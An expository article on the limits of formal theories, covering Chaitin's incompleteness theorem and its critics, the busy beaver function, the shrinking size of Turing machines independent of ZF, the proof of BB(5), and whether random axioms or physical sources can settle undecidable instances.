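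Another reading of Chaitin's claim concerns the limit c(T), the smallest number c such that T does not prove "K(x) > c" for any x. On this reading, which Raatikainen calls the received interpretation, c(T) depends on the complexity of T's axioms and reflects how powerful T is. Michiel van Lambalgen criticised this reading in 1989. According to Raatikainen, van Lambalgen argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength between PA and ZF have the same limit, and that nobody knew whether ZF's limit was higher than PA's.

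Raatikainen replied that the question about PA and ZF has no definite answer until we fix a coding of machines. He constructed a coding in which the limit is 0 for every sound theory from a weak fragment of arithmetic up to ZFC. He defines K(x) as the smallest code number of a machine that prints x, but a similar construction works with the usual definition, which measures length in bits.

Putting a 1 in front of every program of a universal machine U gives a new machine on which the one-bit program 0 is unused. We can make program 0 search ZFC's theorems for one of the form "K′(x) > 1", where K′ is complexity on the new machine, and print the x it finds. If the search succeeded, a one-bit program would print x, and ZFC would have proved a falsehood. So the search fails, and neither PA nor ZFC can prove that any string has complexity above 1 on the new machine. This is true even though K′(x)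 is exactly K(x) + 1 for every string x, where K is complexity on U.

Raatikainen can also make the limit on provable complexity as high as he likes by choosing how machines are coded. He gives code 1 to a machine that prints a theory's axioms, so the axioms have complexity 1, and he assigns a huge number of the following codes to machines that obviously print nothing. The theory can prove that each of these machines prints nothing, so it can prove that the next string to be printed has enormous complexity.

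Even under one fixed, ordinary coding, a theory with a higher limit need not be stronger. Robinson arithmetic is a very weak theory with no induction axiom, while second-order arithmetic is strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics. Let L be the limit for second-order arithmetic, and add to Robinson arithmetic a finite list of true axioms stating which programs of up to L bits never halt. The enlarged theory can prove what every other program of up to L bits prints, so it proves "K(x) > L" for some x. It now has a higher limit than second-order arithmetic, but as Raatikainen observes of a similar example, it can prove hardly any mathematics.

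Complicated axioms do not guarantee a high limit either. Raatikainen considers a huge, irregular collection of equations of the form n = n. Listing them takes a long program, but they all follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself.

The limit c(T) is the smallest n such that, for every string x, T cannot prove that no program of length n or less prints x. Raatikainen instead traces c(T) to the smallest machine that never halts although T cannot prove this, but such a machine need not prevent T from proving that a string is complex. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in T and prints 0 if it finds one. T cannot prove that this program never halts, but it can prove that the program never prints 1, so the program is no obstacle to proving that the string 1 is complex. Chaitin's program P shows that such an n exists, but a shorter program may already set the limit at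 a smaller n.

He is right that the received interpretation mistakes an upper bound for the exact value. On any fixed universal machine, c(T) is at most the complexity of T plus a constant. A theory that proves "K(x) > n" therefore needs at least about n bits of axioms, and this part of Chaitin's claim survives. Salehi adds that a theory with a higher limit than another proves some theorems that the other cannot. These may be only a few facts about short programs, and theories with equal limits can differ greatly in strength.

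A similar dispute concerns the digits of Ω. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, describes a coding in which a theory of minimal complexity can determine a very large number of digits. He also rejects Chaitin's description of the result about Ω as "the strongest possible version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem". A formal theory can determine unusually few of Ω's digits, but other problems are harder to solve. A program that could look up halting answers could compute every digit of Ω, but it still couldn't decide whether an arbitrary program halts on infinitely many inputs. Adding every true Π1 sentence to PA gives a set of axioms that settles every digit of Ω, though no program can list them. These axioms still don't prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, a fairly natural statement about finite combinatorics.

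### Calude and Jürgensen's repair

Calude and Jürgensen tried to save Chaitin's broad principle by changing the measure of complexity. They define δ(x) as K(x) − |x|, the complexity of a sentence minus its length. Both the complexity and the length of "n + 1 = 1 + n" grow as n gets longer, so δ stays bounded. They claim that for every sound theory T there is a number N such that T proves no sentence with δ above N. On this account, a true sentence with a high enough δ is unprovable because it is too complex. *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009) accepted the result and looked for other measures with the same property.

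Salehi argues that the claim is false. Let ⊥ be a contradiction and S any sentence. Every theory proves "⊥ → S" (if ⊥, then S) because it is a tautology. It is longer than S by a fixed number of symbols, and its complexity is lower by at most a constant, so its δ is also lower by at most a constant. If there were sentences with arbitrarily high δ, some of these tautologies would have δ above N, and T would prove them.

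This argument assumes that sentences with arbitrarily high δ exist. Calude and Jürgensen show that such *strings* exist, but most strings are not grammatical sentences. Their proof of the bound N uses only the fact that the grammar of a formal language limits K(x) to the length of x plus a constant, so the bound would hold for every sentence, whether or not T proves it. If it does, the claim is true, but δ cannot identify any unprovable sentences because no sentence has δ above N. If the bound does not hold for every sentence, Salehi's argument refutes the claim. In both cases, δ does not explain why some sentences are unprovable.

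Some measures do satisfy the principle that a theory never proves anything heavier than itself. Giving every theory and every sentence the same weight satisfies it, for example, but is uninformative. Salehi therefore also requires that two theories have equal weight only if they prove the same theorems. He constructs weights that meet both conditions, but shows that no program can compute such weights for ordinary first-order logic. A sentence is provable from logic alone exactly when its negation is equivalent to a contradiction, which under both conditions means that the negation has the same weight as a contradiction. A program that computed the weights could therefore decide which sentences are logically valid, which no program can do.

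Calude and Jürgensen also used δ to estimate how common unprovable truths are. They claim that as n grows, the share of true sentences of length n that T can prove tends to 0. They also claim that the probability that a sentence of length n is true, calculated as a share of all strings of n symbols, stays above some positive number q.

The same tautologies make these two claims incompatible. Suppose the alphabet has 15 symbols and "⊥ →" is two symbols long. If at least a fraction q of the strings of length n − 2 are true sentences, there are at least q × 15^(n−2) such sentences. Putting "⊥ →" in front of each gives a provable sentence of length n, so at least q/225 of all strings of length n are provable sentences. The provable fraction of the true sentences is therefore also at least q/225, and it cannot tend to 0.

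Suppose instead that we count only grammatical sentences, and that adding a few symbols multiplies their number by at most a fixed factor. Then the tautologies, which are all provable, still form a positive share of the true sentences as sentences get longer, and so do the unprovable truths. If G is a true sentence that T cannot prove, then "G and (⊥ → S)" is also true and unprovable for every S, and it is longer than S by only a fixed number of symbols. The exact proportions of provable and unprovable truths depend on the notation.

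## How small can a machine be and still escape set theory?

The number of digits of Ω that a theory can determine depends on the universal machine used to define Ω. The busy beaver function leaves less room for such choices, because Tibor Radó defined it in 1962 for one simple type of Turing machine. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Busy Beaver Frontier* (2020) that this model is so old that nobody can suspect researchers of adjusting it to get the results they wanted. It therefore makes sense to ask for the smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of BB(n).

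Radó's machines work on an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1. A machine with n states has a table of 2n entries, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. An entry either halts the machine or gives a symbol to write, a direction to move and a state to enter next. Each entry has 4n + 1 possible values, so there are (4n + 1)^(2n) machines with n states. They all start on a tape of 0s, and BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any of them takes before halting.

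For example, one machine has states A and B and starts in A. In state A it writes 1 and enters B, moving right if it read 0 and left if it read 1. In state B it halts if it reads 1, and otherwise writes 1, moves left and enters A. This machine halts on its sixth step, and no two-state machine that halts takes longer, so BB(2) = 6. The next values are BB(3) = 21, BB(4) = 107 and BB(5) = 47,176,870.

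### Why a theory proves only finitely many values

BB eventually exceeds every computable function f. Suppose, for example, that a 200-state machine can read a number n from the tape, compute f(n), and then run for more than f(n) steps before it halts. Another 20 states can write n = 1,000 on the blank tape first. The combined machine has 220 states, so BB(220) > f(1,000). Adding a state can always make a halting machine run longer, so BB(n) increases with n, and BB(1,000) > f(1,000) too. The same argument works for every larger n, because the number of states needed to write n grows only with its number of digits.

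Suppose a sound theory T proved the value of BB(n) for infinitely many n. Given any m, a program could list the theorems of T until it found one of the form "BB(n) = k" with n at least m, and then print k. Since BB increases, k would be at least BB(m). The program would therefore compute a function that is never below BB, which is impossible. So T proves only finitely many values of BB. One of Aaronson's proofs derives a contradiction from the assumption that T proves every value, which shows only that T misses at least one.

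A proof that BB(n) = k has to establish whether each n-state machine halts. Michel points out that T therefore cannot prove the value of BB(n) if even one n-state machine runs forever and T cannot prove that it does. Conversely, if T can prove whether each n-state machine halts, it can compare the running times of those that halt and prove the value.

The smallest n for which T cannot prove the value of BB(n) is therefore the size of the smallest machine that T cannot settle. T cannot prove any later value either. If T proved BB(n) = k for some larger n, it could also prove that the unsettled machine has not halted after k steps and therefore never halts.

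### A machine that searches for a contradiction

We can build a machine M that goes through all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, M runs forever. ZF proves that M halts exactly when ZF is inconsistent, so a proof in ZF that M never halts would give a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF has no such proof unless it is inconsistent. Therefore, if ZF is consistent and M has N states, ZF cannot prove the value of BB(N).

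The program R from earlier, which searches for a theorem about itself, would also work. Michel observes that R has to recognise a more complicated formula than "0 = 1", but the proof that it is independent is more elementary. Searching for "0 = 1" suits a small machine because the formula is easy to recognise.

Aaronson credits Oscar Cunningham with the observation that PA can prove ZF consistent if it is given the true value of BB(N). Let b be that value, and add the axiom "BB(N) = b" to PA. PA can verify by calculation that M has not halted after b steps. The new axiom then implies that M never halts, so the enlarged theory proves that ZF is consistent. ZF cannot prove this itself, although it is much stronger than PA. The same argument applies to any consistent formal theory S, because some machine searches S for a contradiction. For large enough n, PA with the true value of BB(n) proves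 that S is consistent.

These results are interesting only if someone can write down M's table. Aaronson illustrates this with a one-state machine "defined" to halt at once if ZF is inconsistent and to run forever otherwise. Such a machine exists, but we cannot tell from the definition which of two trivial tables it has. If ZF is consistent, the machine has the table that obviously makes it run forever. ZF can prove that a machine with this table never halts, but it cannot prove that this is the table the definition describes.

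The axiom of choice makes no difference here. A theorem of Joseph Shoenfield implies that whenever ZFC proves that a machine never halts, ZF does too, so both theories fail at the same n.

### From 7,910 states to 215

Before 2016, nobody had published an upper bound on that n. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked whether n was closer to 10 or to a million, and gave a machine with 7,910 states.

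Yedidia and Aaronson's machine does not search ZF directly, but looks for a counterexample to a statement about certain graphs that Harvey Friedman had shown to be equivalent to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZF. To avoid writing the machine's table by hand, they created a programming language, Laconic, and compilers that turned its programs into Turing machines with as few states as possible. This gave about 400,000 states. Most of the further reduction came from having the machine write a compact program on its tape and then run it with a built-in interpreter.

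Stefan O'Rear soon reduced the number of states to 1,919 and then to 748. His 748-state machine searches ZF for a contradiction, so it does not depend on Friedman's result, which has no published proof. The table follows the history in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page maintained by busy beaver researchers. Michel gives later dates for both of O'Rear's machines, with the first in September 2016.

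| States | Date | Found by | Formal verification | AI systems listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | None linked | None |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None linked | None |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | None linked | None |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | None linked | None |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None linked | None |
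| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | None linked | None |
| 588, then 549 | July 2025 | Andrew Wade | None linked | None |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade | None linked | None |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | None linked | None |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | "Mira" | Rocq file | ChatGPT for the machine, Claude for the formal proof |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer | Rocq file | ChatGPT for the machine, GPT and Claude for the formal proof |
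| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq file | Claude for the formal proof |

Some of the savings came from better compilers and others from logic. Wade's 432-state machine omits the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. ZF is consistent if and only if it is consistent without this axiom, so the machine can search for a contradiction using the shorter list of axioms.

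Formal verification matters because testing cannot show whether such a machine is correct. If ZF is consistent, the machine should run forever, but a machine with a programming error may run forever too. Someone has to prove that the machine defined by the table halts exactly when ZF is inconsistent. In September 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues) still described the 636- and 432-state results as pending verification.

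The three smallest machines have files for Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). For the 335-state machine, BusyBeaverWiki cites only a chat message. No proof assistant can remove the assumption that ZF is consistent. On 5 November 2026, the record on BusyBeaverWiki was still 215 states.

In February 2026, Matthew House modified Wade's machine for two other theories. For the first, he replaced the set-theoretic axioms with a short list strong enough to reproduce PA, which gave a 372-state machine that PA cannot settle. For the second, he added axioms that go far beyond ZFC, including one asserting that very large infinite sets called subtle cardinals exist. That machine has 493 states, only 61 more than Wade's. The number of states depends on how briefly someone can write the axioms and a proof checker, so it is a poor measure of a theory's strength.

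The 215-state machine also lowers the bound for PA from House's 372 states to 215. ZF proves everything that PA proves about numbers, and ZF cannot prove its own consistency, so PA cannot prove that ZF is consistent either.

### How BB(5) was settled

ZF can prove the values up to BB(5), so the first value it cannot prove lies between BB(6) and BB(215). In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. The machine repeatedly divides a number x on its tape by 3 and checks the remainder. If the remainder is 0, it replaces x with (5x + 18)/3. If the remainder is 1, it replaces x with (5x + 22)/3, and if the remainder is 2, it halts. Starting from 0, x becomes 6, 16, 34 and so on up to 12,284, which leaves remainder 2.

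The rule resembles the Collatz rule, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd x with 3x + 1. The Collatz conjecture, which is still open, is that repeating this rule from any positive whole number eventually leads to 1.

Finding this machine showed only that BB(5) is at least 47,176,870. To prove equality, someone had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps never halts. In 2022, Tristan Stérin started an online collaboration to do this, and most of its contributors had no academic affiliation.

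There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but many differ only in entries that the machine never uses. Blanchard and colleagues start with an empty table and run it until it reaches a missing entry. They consider each way of filling in that entry and continue. For example, if the first entry says to write 0, move right and stay in state A, the machine runs forever without using the other nine entries, so one check covers 21^9 tables. The method also avoids repeating machines that differ only in the names of their states, and leaves 181,385,789 machines.

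Algorithms called deciders handled almost all of these. No decider can work for every machine, so each one targets a family with similar behaviour. To prove that a machine never halts, most deciders look for a set of configurations, where a configuration consists of the tape, the head's position and the current state. The set must contain the starting configuration and no halting one, and a step from any configuration in the set must lead to one in the set. The machine can then never leave the set, so it never halts.

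Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, as Rocq was then called. Coq checks that the enumeration and the deciders are correct and also runs them, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file that contains the definitions and the theorem. By contrast, for the proof of BB(4) he published in 1983, Allen Brady examined the last machines from printouts and determined "to the author's satisfaction" that they never stop. The Coq proof also confirms his value for BB(4).

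A proof in Rocq does not automatically show that ZF can prove the result, because Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF in some respects. But according to BusyBeaverWiki, the proof of BB(5) uses only techniques that ZF can formalise.

### The state of BB(6)

In 2010, the best lower bound for BB(6) was about 10^36,534. In 2022, Pavel Kropitz found a machine that runs for more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, where each 10 is the exponent of the one below. In June 2025, mxdys raised the bound to a tower of 2s whose height is the value of a tower of 65,536 2s, as Aaronson reported in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*.

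Shawn Ligocki, another contributor, explained in a comment on Aaronson's post that these machines have the same structure as the five-state winner. Each applies a fast-growing function to a number, checks a remainder, and either halts or repeats. The function is roughly multiplication for the five-state winner, exponentiation for Kropitz's machine, and a tower of exponents for the new one.

The enumeration for six states contains about 33 billion machines. At the end of February 2026, 1,214 of them remained undecided, according to BusyBeaverWiki's bulletin *TMBR* (2026). On 30 October, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed 608 undecided machines counting equivalent ones once, or 1,303 counting them separately. The page also gives an informal count of 998 but doesn't explain how it relates to the other two. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of September's rise in solved machines to the growing use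 of AI solvers.

Many of the remaining machines follow rules like those in the Collatz conjecture. The best known is Antihydra, which probabilistic arguments suggest will run forever, though nobody has proved it. In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini models to find more machines of this type. Their system simulates a machine, compresses its tape into repeating blocks, and asks a language model to propose rules for how the block lengths change. The system then writes a proof of the rules and checks it in Lean, another proof assistant.

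For eleven six-state machines with no earlier published analysis, the system proved that each machine halts if and only if a particular sequence of numbers reaches a halting condition. This turns each halting question into an arithmetic question but does not answer it. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call the machines Cryptids, the community's name for machines whose halting depends on a hard open problem. They use the term more loosely, requiring only that the question is unresolved.

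Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). They make the prediction partly as a joke, because similar ones have failed. Radó called the problem of BB(4) "entirely hopeless" in 1963, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would prove the value of BB(5). But pessimism is more justified for BB(6), because a proof would have to resolve Antihydra and every other six-state Cryptid.

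### Where might ZF first fail?

Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10). Both conjectures remain unproved.

One of his reasons was that a few people working occasionally had already reduced the record from over a million states to fewer than a thousand, so there was little reason to think they were near the true minimum. The record has since dropped from 748 to 215, which supports this. His other reason was that five- and six-state machines already involve Collatz-like problems. John Conway proved in 1972 that a general family of such problems is undecidable. Dos Santos and colleagues note that Conway's result does not show that any particular machine is independent of ZFC, and they call it speculative to suggest that six-state machines come close to that limit.

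Whether a machine halts can also be hard to settle without being independent of ZF. Researchers have verified in Lean a 25-state machine that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so a proof of the value of BB(25) would in principle settle the conjecture. But nobody has shown that the conjecture is independent of ZF, and it may have an ordinary proof.

Aaronson pointed to fairly elementary statements that PA cannot prove, such as Goodstein's theorem. This is only indirect evidence, because PA proves every individual instance of that theorem, whereas the conjecture requires a single machine for which PA cannot settle whether it halts.

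After the new bound on BB(6) in 2025, Aaronson wondered whether ZFC might fail to determine the value of BB(n) for n as small as 7, 8 or 9. When a reader asked why, he replied that he had "no idea" but felt he should lower his earlier estimate. The new bound comes from a machine that halts, so ZF can prove that it halts. The bound shows that six-state machines can behave in very complicated ways, which makes it more plausible that ZFC fails at a small n, but it doesn't identify any machine whose halting ZF cannot settle.

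The method behind the record machines may not reach 20 states. There are about 2^197 tables with 20 states, counting those that differ only in the names of their states as the same, so specifying one takes about 200 bits. A 215-state table takes about 2,800. A 20-state machine of the same design would have to fit the axioms of a theory like ZF and a proof checker into those 200 bits. If the conjecture is true, the 20-state machine that makes it true may have no visible connection to set theory, and proving that ZF cannot settle whether it halts would require a different method.

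Refuting the conjecture looks even harder, because it would require showing that ZF can prove whether each 20-state machine halts. Aaronson expects this to be astronomically harder than settling P versus NP, the central open problem of theoretical computer science.

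## Can further evidence help with the instances that remain?

A sound theory settles only finitely many digits of Ω and values of BB. To learn about the rest, we could look for patterns in the digits we have, add axioms that are very probably true, search for the answers in nature, or run more programs. For Ω, mathematicians have proved fairly exact limits on what the first three methods can achieve, but running more programs does eventually produce the right digits.

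### Learning from the other digits

Suppose a program, which we call a forecaster, predicts the digits of Ω one at a time. Before each digit, it gives a probability that the digit is 1. We then tell it the true value, which it can use in later predictions. If it gave probability p to the true value, its log loss on that digit is −log₂ p bits. A forecaster that always gives probability 1/2 has a log loss of exactly 1 bit per digit.

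Suppose a forecaster assigns probability 0.6 to one of the two values of each digit and is right 60 per cent of the time. It loses 0.74 bits when it is right and 1.32 bits when it is wrong, an average of 0.971 bits per digit. Over a million digits, this saves about 29,000 bits compared with always assigning 1/2. No computable forecaster can sustain even this small advantage on Ω, because for each one there is a constant c such that its total loss on the first n digits is at least n − c for every n.

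The proof turns predictions into bets. We start with one dollar and, before each digit, divide all our money between 0 and 1 in proportion to the forecaster's probabilities. The winning stake pays double, so each digit multiplies our money by 2p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the true value. If the total loss after n digits is L bits, we have 2^(n−L) dollars. A loss 20 bits below n therefore turns one dollar into about a million.

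These bets would be fair if the digits came from coin flips, so the betting scheme is what is called a martingale. *On Resource-bounded versions of the van Lambalgen theorem* (2017) defines a sequence as Martin-Löf random if no martingale whose winnings a program can approximate from below makes unlimited money on it. Ω is Martin-Löf random, so our money never exceeds 2^c dollars for some constant c. Therefore n − L is at most c.

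This also follows from the fact that the first n digits of Ω are incompressible up to a constant. With fair bets on coin flips, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 4^k dollars is at most 1 in 4^k. The strings of flips at which this first happens are so rare that each can be output by a program about k bits shorter than the string. If the forecaster made unlimited money on Ω, it would reach 4^k dollars for every k, so some initial stretches of Ω would be compressible by as many bits as we like.

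The constant c depends on the forecaster. A program that contained the 64 digits computed by Calude, Dinneen and Shu could predict them with certainty, assign probability 1/2 to each later digit, and save 64 bits on that Ω. In general, a forecaster can save at most about as many bits as its program contains. To prove this, we give every forecaster with a self-delimiting program of ℓ bits a starting stake of 2^(−ℓ) dollars. The stakes add up to at most one dollar, and a program can approximate the combined winnings from below, so the winnings stay under some fixed limit of 2^d dollars. Therefore no forecaster can save more than ℓ + d bits.

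The theorem limits the forecaster's gains but not its losses. If the forecaster kept putting 0.6 on one value or the other, it would be right about half the time in the long run and lose 1.029 bits per digit on average, which is worse than always assigning 1/2.

The other digits of Ω don't help because Ω is random, which is a stronger property than bi-immunity. This result wouldn't follow merely from a theory settling only finitely many instances. Suppose we write every digit of Ω twice. A sound theory still settles only finitely many positions in the new sequence, because each one gives a digit of Ω. But a forecaster can assign probability 1/2 to the first copy of each digit and use the answer to predict the second with certainty, so it loses only about n/2 bits over n positions. In the halting problem, one answer can also settle infinitely many others, because a program halts if and only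 if its padded copies do.

So far, the forecaster has seen only the earlier digits. Later ones might be more useful, and Michiel van Lambalgen's theorem covers that case. *Generalization of van Lambalgen's theorem and blind randomness for conditional probabilities* (2013) dates the theorem to 1987, and *Layerwise computability and image randomness* (2016) states it for the two halves of a single sequence. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if its even digits are random and its odd digits are random relative to the even ones. "Relative to" means that a betting scheme makes only limited money on the odd digits even if it can look up any even digit. A forecaster with access to every even digit of Ω, including those far ahead, therefore still loses at least n − c bits on the first n odd digits.

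To see why, suppose a scheme made unlimited money on the odd digits of Ω by looking up the even ones. We could run the same scheme on two independent sequences of coin flips, looking up the first and betting on the second. The bets are fair whatever the first sequence is, so the chance of ever reaching 2^k dollars is at most 1 in 2^k. If the scheme reaches that amount, a program can detect it. A random sequence avoids such rare events once k is large enough, but on Ω the scheme would reach 2^k dollars for every k, which contradicts the randomness of Ω.

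The theorem does not hold for every definition of randomness. A sequence is computably random if no martingale whose winnings a program can compute exactly makes unlimited money on it. *Uniform van Lambalgen's theorem fails for computable randomness* (2015) constructs a sequence that is not computably random, although its odd digits are computably random and its even digits are computably random relative to the odd ones. So for weaker kinds of randomness, checking two halves separately can miss a pattern that runs across both.

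### Axioms chosen by coin flips

Lipton (2011), in *Random Axioms and Gödel Incompleteness*, proposed getting new axioms from physical randomness. Suppose we flip a coin 20,000 times to get a string x and add the axiom "K(x) ≥ 19,000" to PA, where K(x) is again the length of the shortest ordinary (not necessarily self-delimiting) program for x. Fewer than 1 in 2^1000 of all 20,000-bit strings have a program shorter than 19,000 bits, so the axiom is almost certainly true. If PA's proof checker takes about 10,000 bits, as in the earlier example, PA cannot prove the axiom on its own.

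We can add as many of these axioms as we like. Lipton considered adding one for every length n, each stating that a randomly chosen n-bit string has complexity at least n − 2 log₂ n − C. The probability that at least one axiom is false is then less than 1 in 2^(C−1), or about 1 in 500,000 for C = 20. If the axioms are all true, Chaitin's theorem implies that no program can list them, so the result is not a formal theory and the usual limits on formal theories do not apply to it. Lipton asked whether it could prove anything interesting, such as the consistency of PA.

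Alexander Shen posted a negative answer in the comments the next day. *Are Random Axioms Useful?* (Shen, 2011) gives the proof, and *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) develops it further. In both papers, if PA proves that at most a fraction δ of the members of some finite set lack a property R, we may pick a member x at random and add "x has R" as an axiom. We may repeat this, letting each step depend on the earlier outcomes, as long as the δs add up to no more than a bound ε fixed at the start, such as 2^(−1000).

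Bienvenu and colleagues prove a soundness theorem that bounds the probability of ever adding or proving a false statement by ε. If we planned all the random choices in advance, we could add up the chances of error. When later choices depend on earlier outcomes, the proof works backwards from the end of the procedure to show that, from any point where every statement added so far is true, the chance of a later error is at most the remaining budget.

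The conservation theorem concerns a statement φ that we choose before flipping any coins. If the procedure proves φ with probability greater than ε, then PA proves φ without the new axioms.

The proof is easiest with one random axiom. Suppose PA proves that at most a fraction ε of the strings of some length lack R. Suppose also that for more than a fraction ε of these strings, adding the axiom "x has R" would let PA prove φ. PA can prove by counting that at least one string in this second group has R. For each string in the group, PA also proves that if it has R, then φ. PA therefore proves φ without having to prove which string has R. With several random axioms, the same argument applies to each choice in turn, from the last to the first.

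If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so the probability that our coin-flipped axiom lets PA prove it is at most 1 in 2^1000. The same bound holds for any particular digit of Ω that PA cannot determine. Adding infinitely many axioms does not help, because a proof can use only finitely many of them.

The procedure does settle some new instances, since "K(x) ≥ 19,000" is an unprovable answer to a question about x. But the coin flips determine both the question and its answer, so someone who wants to know about a string chosen in some other way learns nothing from the new axiom. The axiom's high probability comes entirely from counting the strings that have short programs.

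Random axioms may still greatly shorten proofs of statements that PA can prove. The argument for conservation combines a separate proof for each of the strings x₁ to xₜ, so the ordinary proof can be exponentially longer than the one that uses a random axiom. Bienvenu and colleagues show that if we could always keep this increase polynomial, then NP would equal PSPACE. NP contains the problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a program can check quickly. PSPACE contains those that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger.

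The savings come from randomized tests. Suppose we want to show that two complicated expressions define the same polynomial of degree at most 10, working modulo a prime just above a billion. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 10 points. If we pick a point at random, we can therefore add the axiom "if they agree here, they agree everywhere", which is false with probability below 1 in 100 million. Calculating both expressions at that point then replaces a long algebraic proof. Bienvenu and colleagues use a series of such steps to obtain short probabilistic proofs for a family of logical formulas that is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

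The axioms are weak because we choose the strings at random. Bienvenu and colleagues also consider rₙ, the alphabetically first n-bit string with complexity at least n. The axiom "K(rₙ) ≥ n" lets PA decide whether each program of up to n − c bits halts, for some constant c. We can run programs until we have found a description shorter than n bits for every n-bit string before rₙ. This takes longer than any halting program of up to n − c bits takes to halt, so any such program still running by then will never halt.

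With other strings, we can add almost all true axioms of this kind and gain very little. For any φ that PA cannot prove, we can choose all but a fraction 2^(−c) of the strings of every length n and add "K(x) ≥ n − c" for each, without making φ provable. The axiom "K(rₙ) ≥ n" is useful because rₙ is the *first* string of high complexity, and finding that string requires knowledge that we do not get from coin flips.

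### Physical sources and mathematical insight

Gödel thought it possible that mathematicians would keep recognising new axioms in a way no machine could imitate, and so eventually answer every clearly posed yes-or-no question. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, asks whether any process in nature could do this. The incompleteness theorem applies only to axioms that a program can list, so it does not rule this out.

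A completion of PA is a consistent set of sentences that includes PA's theorems and contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. The sentences in it need not all be true. No program can produce a completion, but some tasks that are impossible for programs are easy with random choices. For example, no program given only the number n can always print an n-bit string that can't be compressed to half its length, because the program and n would together be a short description of the string. Choosing the bits by rolling dice almost always produces such a string. Levin also describes an artificial theory that no program can complete, although choosing axioms at random from a list of pairs completes it with probability 99 per cent.

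Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that a program with access to coin flips completes PA with probability zero, and Levin proves a sharper version. He considers a universal program u that answers some questions yes, others no, and runs forever on the rest. The task is to answer every question of n bits while agreeing with u wherever u answers. A randomised program succeeds with probability at most a constant times 2^(−n).

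Randomly guessing how many of the 2^n questions u answers does nearly as well as this bound allows. If the guess is right, we can find all of u's answers by the counting method used earlier for halting programs, and answer the other questions however we like. For n = 20, the guess is right about once in a million tries.

Levin's main theorem applies to completions from any source, including those that are neither programs nor random processes. It uses mutual information, which for strings a and b is K(a) + K(b) − K(a, b), roughly the number of bits we save by describing the two together. Records of two separate runs of 1,000 coin flips almost certainly have very little mutual information, while a random 1,000-bit string and its copy have about 1,000 bits. Levin proves that any full set of consistent answers to the n-bit questions has nearly n bits of mutual information with an initial stretch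 of Ω slightly longer than n digits.

Andrei Muchnik pointed out to Levin that a sequence which can be computed from every completion must already be computable. Ω is not computable, so we cannot read its digits from every completion. Levin explains that to extract the information about Ω, we may also need to know the completion's complexity, which the completion does not reveal in a usable form.

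He had proved in earlier work that running a program on a string adds at most a constant amount to its mutual information with Ω. Coin flips can add k bits, but only with a probability of about 2^(−k). According to *A Variant Of Chaitin's Omega function* (2025), Ω remains random relative to all 2-random sequences, meaning those that are random even relative to the answers to the halting problem. An infinite sequence of coin flips is 2-random with probability 1, so a forecaster that can consult the whole sequence still loses at least n − c bits on the first n digits of Ω.

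These theorems are about programs and randomness. To extend them to everything in nature, Levin assumes his Independence Postulate. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence X, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate a sequence Y in the physical world. Under the postulate, the mutual information of X and Y is less than k + n + c, where c is a small constant.

For example, a fairly short statement defines the first million digits of Ω. The postulate would be false if a few hundred bits could tell someone where to find a book containing those digits. The Church–Turing thesis, which says that programs can compute whatever any effective procedure can, does not rule out such a book, because some program prints any finite text. The length of the directions to the book also counts towards the limit, because long enough directions could contain the digits themselves.

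Levin says the postulate is unprovable and compares it to the physical principle that no engine can extract power from uniform heat. He supports it by arguing that scientists explain complicated processes in terms of simpler deterministic and random ones, and neither kind creates information about a mathematical target. An unlimited source of such information would therefore have to be an elementary process with no further explanation. He accepts that nobody can rule out such a process.

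If the postulate is true, Gödel's hope fails for human insight as well as for machines, because the writings of mathematicians are physical sequences. Someone who believes that mathematicians have an elementary ability to perceive mathematical truth would reject the postulate, and Levin's theorem would not prove them wrong. But the theorem implies that consistent answers to all questions of up to a million bits would contain nearly a million bits of information about Ω, so anyone who thinks mathematicians could give such answers would have to believe that insight can supply that much. The postulate still allows a modest amount of insight, such as recognizing a few short axioms.

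### Ever stronger axioms

Large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist, are short but settle many statements that ZF leaves open. But adding true axioms that a program can list gives another sound formal theory with the same kind of limit. An extra axiom of 500 bits raises Chaitin's bound on how many digits of Ω the theory can determine by only about 500.

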